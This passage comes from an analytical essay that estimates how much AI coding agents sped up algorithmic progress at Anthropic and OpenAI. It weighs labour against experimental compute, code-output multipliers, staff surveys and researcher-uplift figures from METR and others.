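Anthropic might also have been slow to add compute. For labour to account for 80% of the combined effect at constant prices, experimental compute could have risen by a factor of at most k^0.31, which in logarithmic terms is less than a third of the recommended increase. A fourfold rise in researchers' productivity would then have increased their compute only 1.5-fold. Tadepalli finds this implausible after a year, because leading labs watch their chip allocation closely. In August, OpenAI moved chips between models within a week, which supports his view that labs can reallocate compute quickly.

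The total supply of compute is a harder limit. Growth in experimental compute at its old rate can't explain an acceleration, for the same reason that growth in training compute can't. By You's estimate, Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023. If the total stayed on that path and experiments already used half of it, Anthropic could at most have doubled experimental compute relative to the old trend, and only by taking every chip from final training and customers. With researchers four times as productive, labour's share would then be at least 71%. However, the fourfold figure is an average since 2023, so growth may have been faster in the past year, which would leave more room for Tadepalli's explanation.

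Data on how Anthropic allocated its compute over time would help settle this. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. That check might not have separated experiments from other capabilities work, but it would have narrowed the possibilities.

The exponents are at least as uncertain as the supply of chips. Greenblatt considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Barlark reports that Tadepalli expects the true figure to be below 0.55, because Epoch AI estimates that labs spend less on staff than on research compute. That inference is sound only if labs divide their budgets well between the two.

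| Assumption | Labour's share of the combined effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Compute rises as much as productivity | 55% | 44% |
| The same, with a labour exponent of 0.7 | 70% | 56% |
| The same, with a labour exponent of 0.3 | 30% | 24% |
| Cost of another chip doubles with each doubling of compute | 78% | 62% |
| Productivity rises fourfold and compute only doubles | 71% | 57% |
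| Compute stays on its old path | 100% | 80% |

The last column assumes that labour and experimental compute together explain 80% of the acceleration.

### Compute bought because of AI

If Anthropic bought more chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI could reasonably get credit for those chips too. Barlark reports that Tadepalli offers this as a charitable reading of METR's 80% figure. On that reading, Tadepalli and METR would disagree about whether to credit AI for the chips, even though they might agree about what happened at the company.

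Suppose that k is 2.5 and the lab raises its compute to match, so that algorithmic progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. Without AI, the lab would have had no reason to buy the extra chips, so the entire gain would disappear. With AI but no extra chips, progress would have been 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7, times as fast, so capping experimental compute would remove more than half of the gain. These losses add up to more than 100% of the gain because AI and compute each make the other more useful.

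The right way to assign credit depends on what the number is for. Tadepalli argues that his result strengthens the case for regulations that restrict research compute. The 1.7 is the relevant figure for that purpose, and also for self-sustaining acceleration, which by definition can't rely on more chips. Under Anthropic's safety policy, a 44% share might still count as a substantial part of a doubling, but the policy has no rule for chips that a lab buys because its agents can use them.

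Crediting AI with everything it causes also has no obvious stopping point. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year. That revenue comes largely from selling access to AI and helps pay for research compute, so AI could get credit for that compute even if it had never helped a researcher.

### From eight times the code to research uplift

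An independent estimate of k would show whether AI alone could have doubled Anthropic's progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

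METR researcher Thomas Kwa worked out what the eightfold rise would mean for research if the new code were as good as the old. He assumed that researchers used to spend half of their time coding and that AI didn't help with anything else. Multiplying the two kinds of work together, with equal weights, gives

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa found that this estimate barely depends on how easily code can replace other work, because researchers change how they divide their time as AI speeds up coding. If code is a poor substitute for thinking and discussion, they shift time from coding to those, so their output of code could have risen eightfold only if AI had made coding extremely fast. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, and a smaller speedup produces the same amount of code.

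| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The quality of the code matters more. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than the code that experiments depend on, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, open-source developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they were allowed to use AI. Dividing Anthropic's output by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, which implies an uplift of about 2.

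Researchers also write code that they wouldn't have bothered with before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Since the company would otherwise have left most such work undone, saving four years of labour on it added much less than four years of progress. After weighing these problems, Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. He notes that others at METR disagree.

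Greenblatt's estimate is lower. He asks how much faster all employees would have to work, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, for the company to do equally well without AI. His low-confidence guess for Mythos Preview was about 1.55 times as fast. Having k times as many employees helps a company much less than having employees who work k times as fast, so surveys that don't define "productivity" can produce very different answers.

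The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's survey of 130 research staff, which asked about their output on projects they would have worked on anyway. This excludes the extra low-value work, but Anthropic still expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty in judging their own speed. The developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%.

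| Estimate of researcher uplift | Overall progress, compute on its old path | Overall progress, compute rising equally |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 1.55 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Kwa, 2.5 | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
| Staff survey, 4 | 1.8 times | 3.0 times |

These figures come from Greenblatt's formula and his two-thirds share for algorithms. His own uplift estimate implies a gain of about 1.2, in line with *My picture of the present in AI*, which puts overall progress at 1.15 to 1.2 times its former pace for a 1.6-fold speedup in engineering. Kwa's estimate gives a doubling only if experimental compute also rises 2.5-fold, as Tadepalli's argument predicts. The match with METR's measurement gives Tadepalli's argument some support, but the survey figure with no extra compute fits almost as well. Kwa's estimate also leaves out help with work other than coding, and none of the rows accounts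 for ideas getting harder to find.

AI's help with that other work is improving but uneven. Anthropic gives each new model a script that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the script run faster. Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In 129 research sessions where a person had made a poor decision, an AI judge preferred Mythos Preview's proposed next step to the person's 64% of the time. Anthropic chose those moments because the person's decision could be improved on, so the result doesn't show that the model has better judgement in general.

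### Code, experiments and ECI scores at OpenAI

OpenAI's measures of output have similar limits. Experiments per active experimenter are a closer measure of research than lines of code, but OpenAI's record number could be due to either extra chips or more productive researchers. In November, its agents did better on some types of task than others, which also supports Kwa's distinction between kinds of code.

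As nostalgebraist pointed out, OpenAI's ECI scores have risen at a steady pace since 2024. This is only weak evidence against a large effect from agents, because OpenAI's researchers began to use agents heavily only in mid-2026, and many of the methods the agents helped find may not have reached a released model yet.
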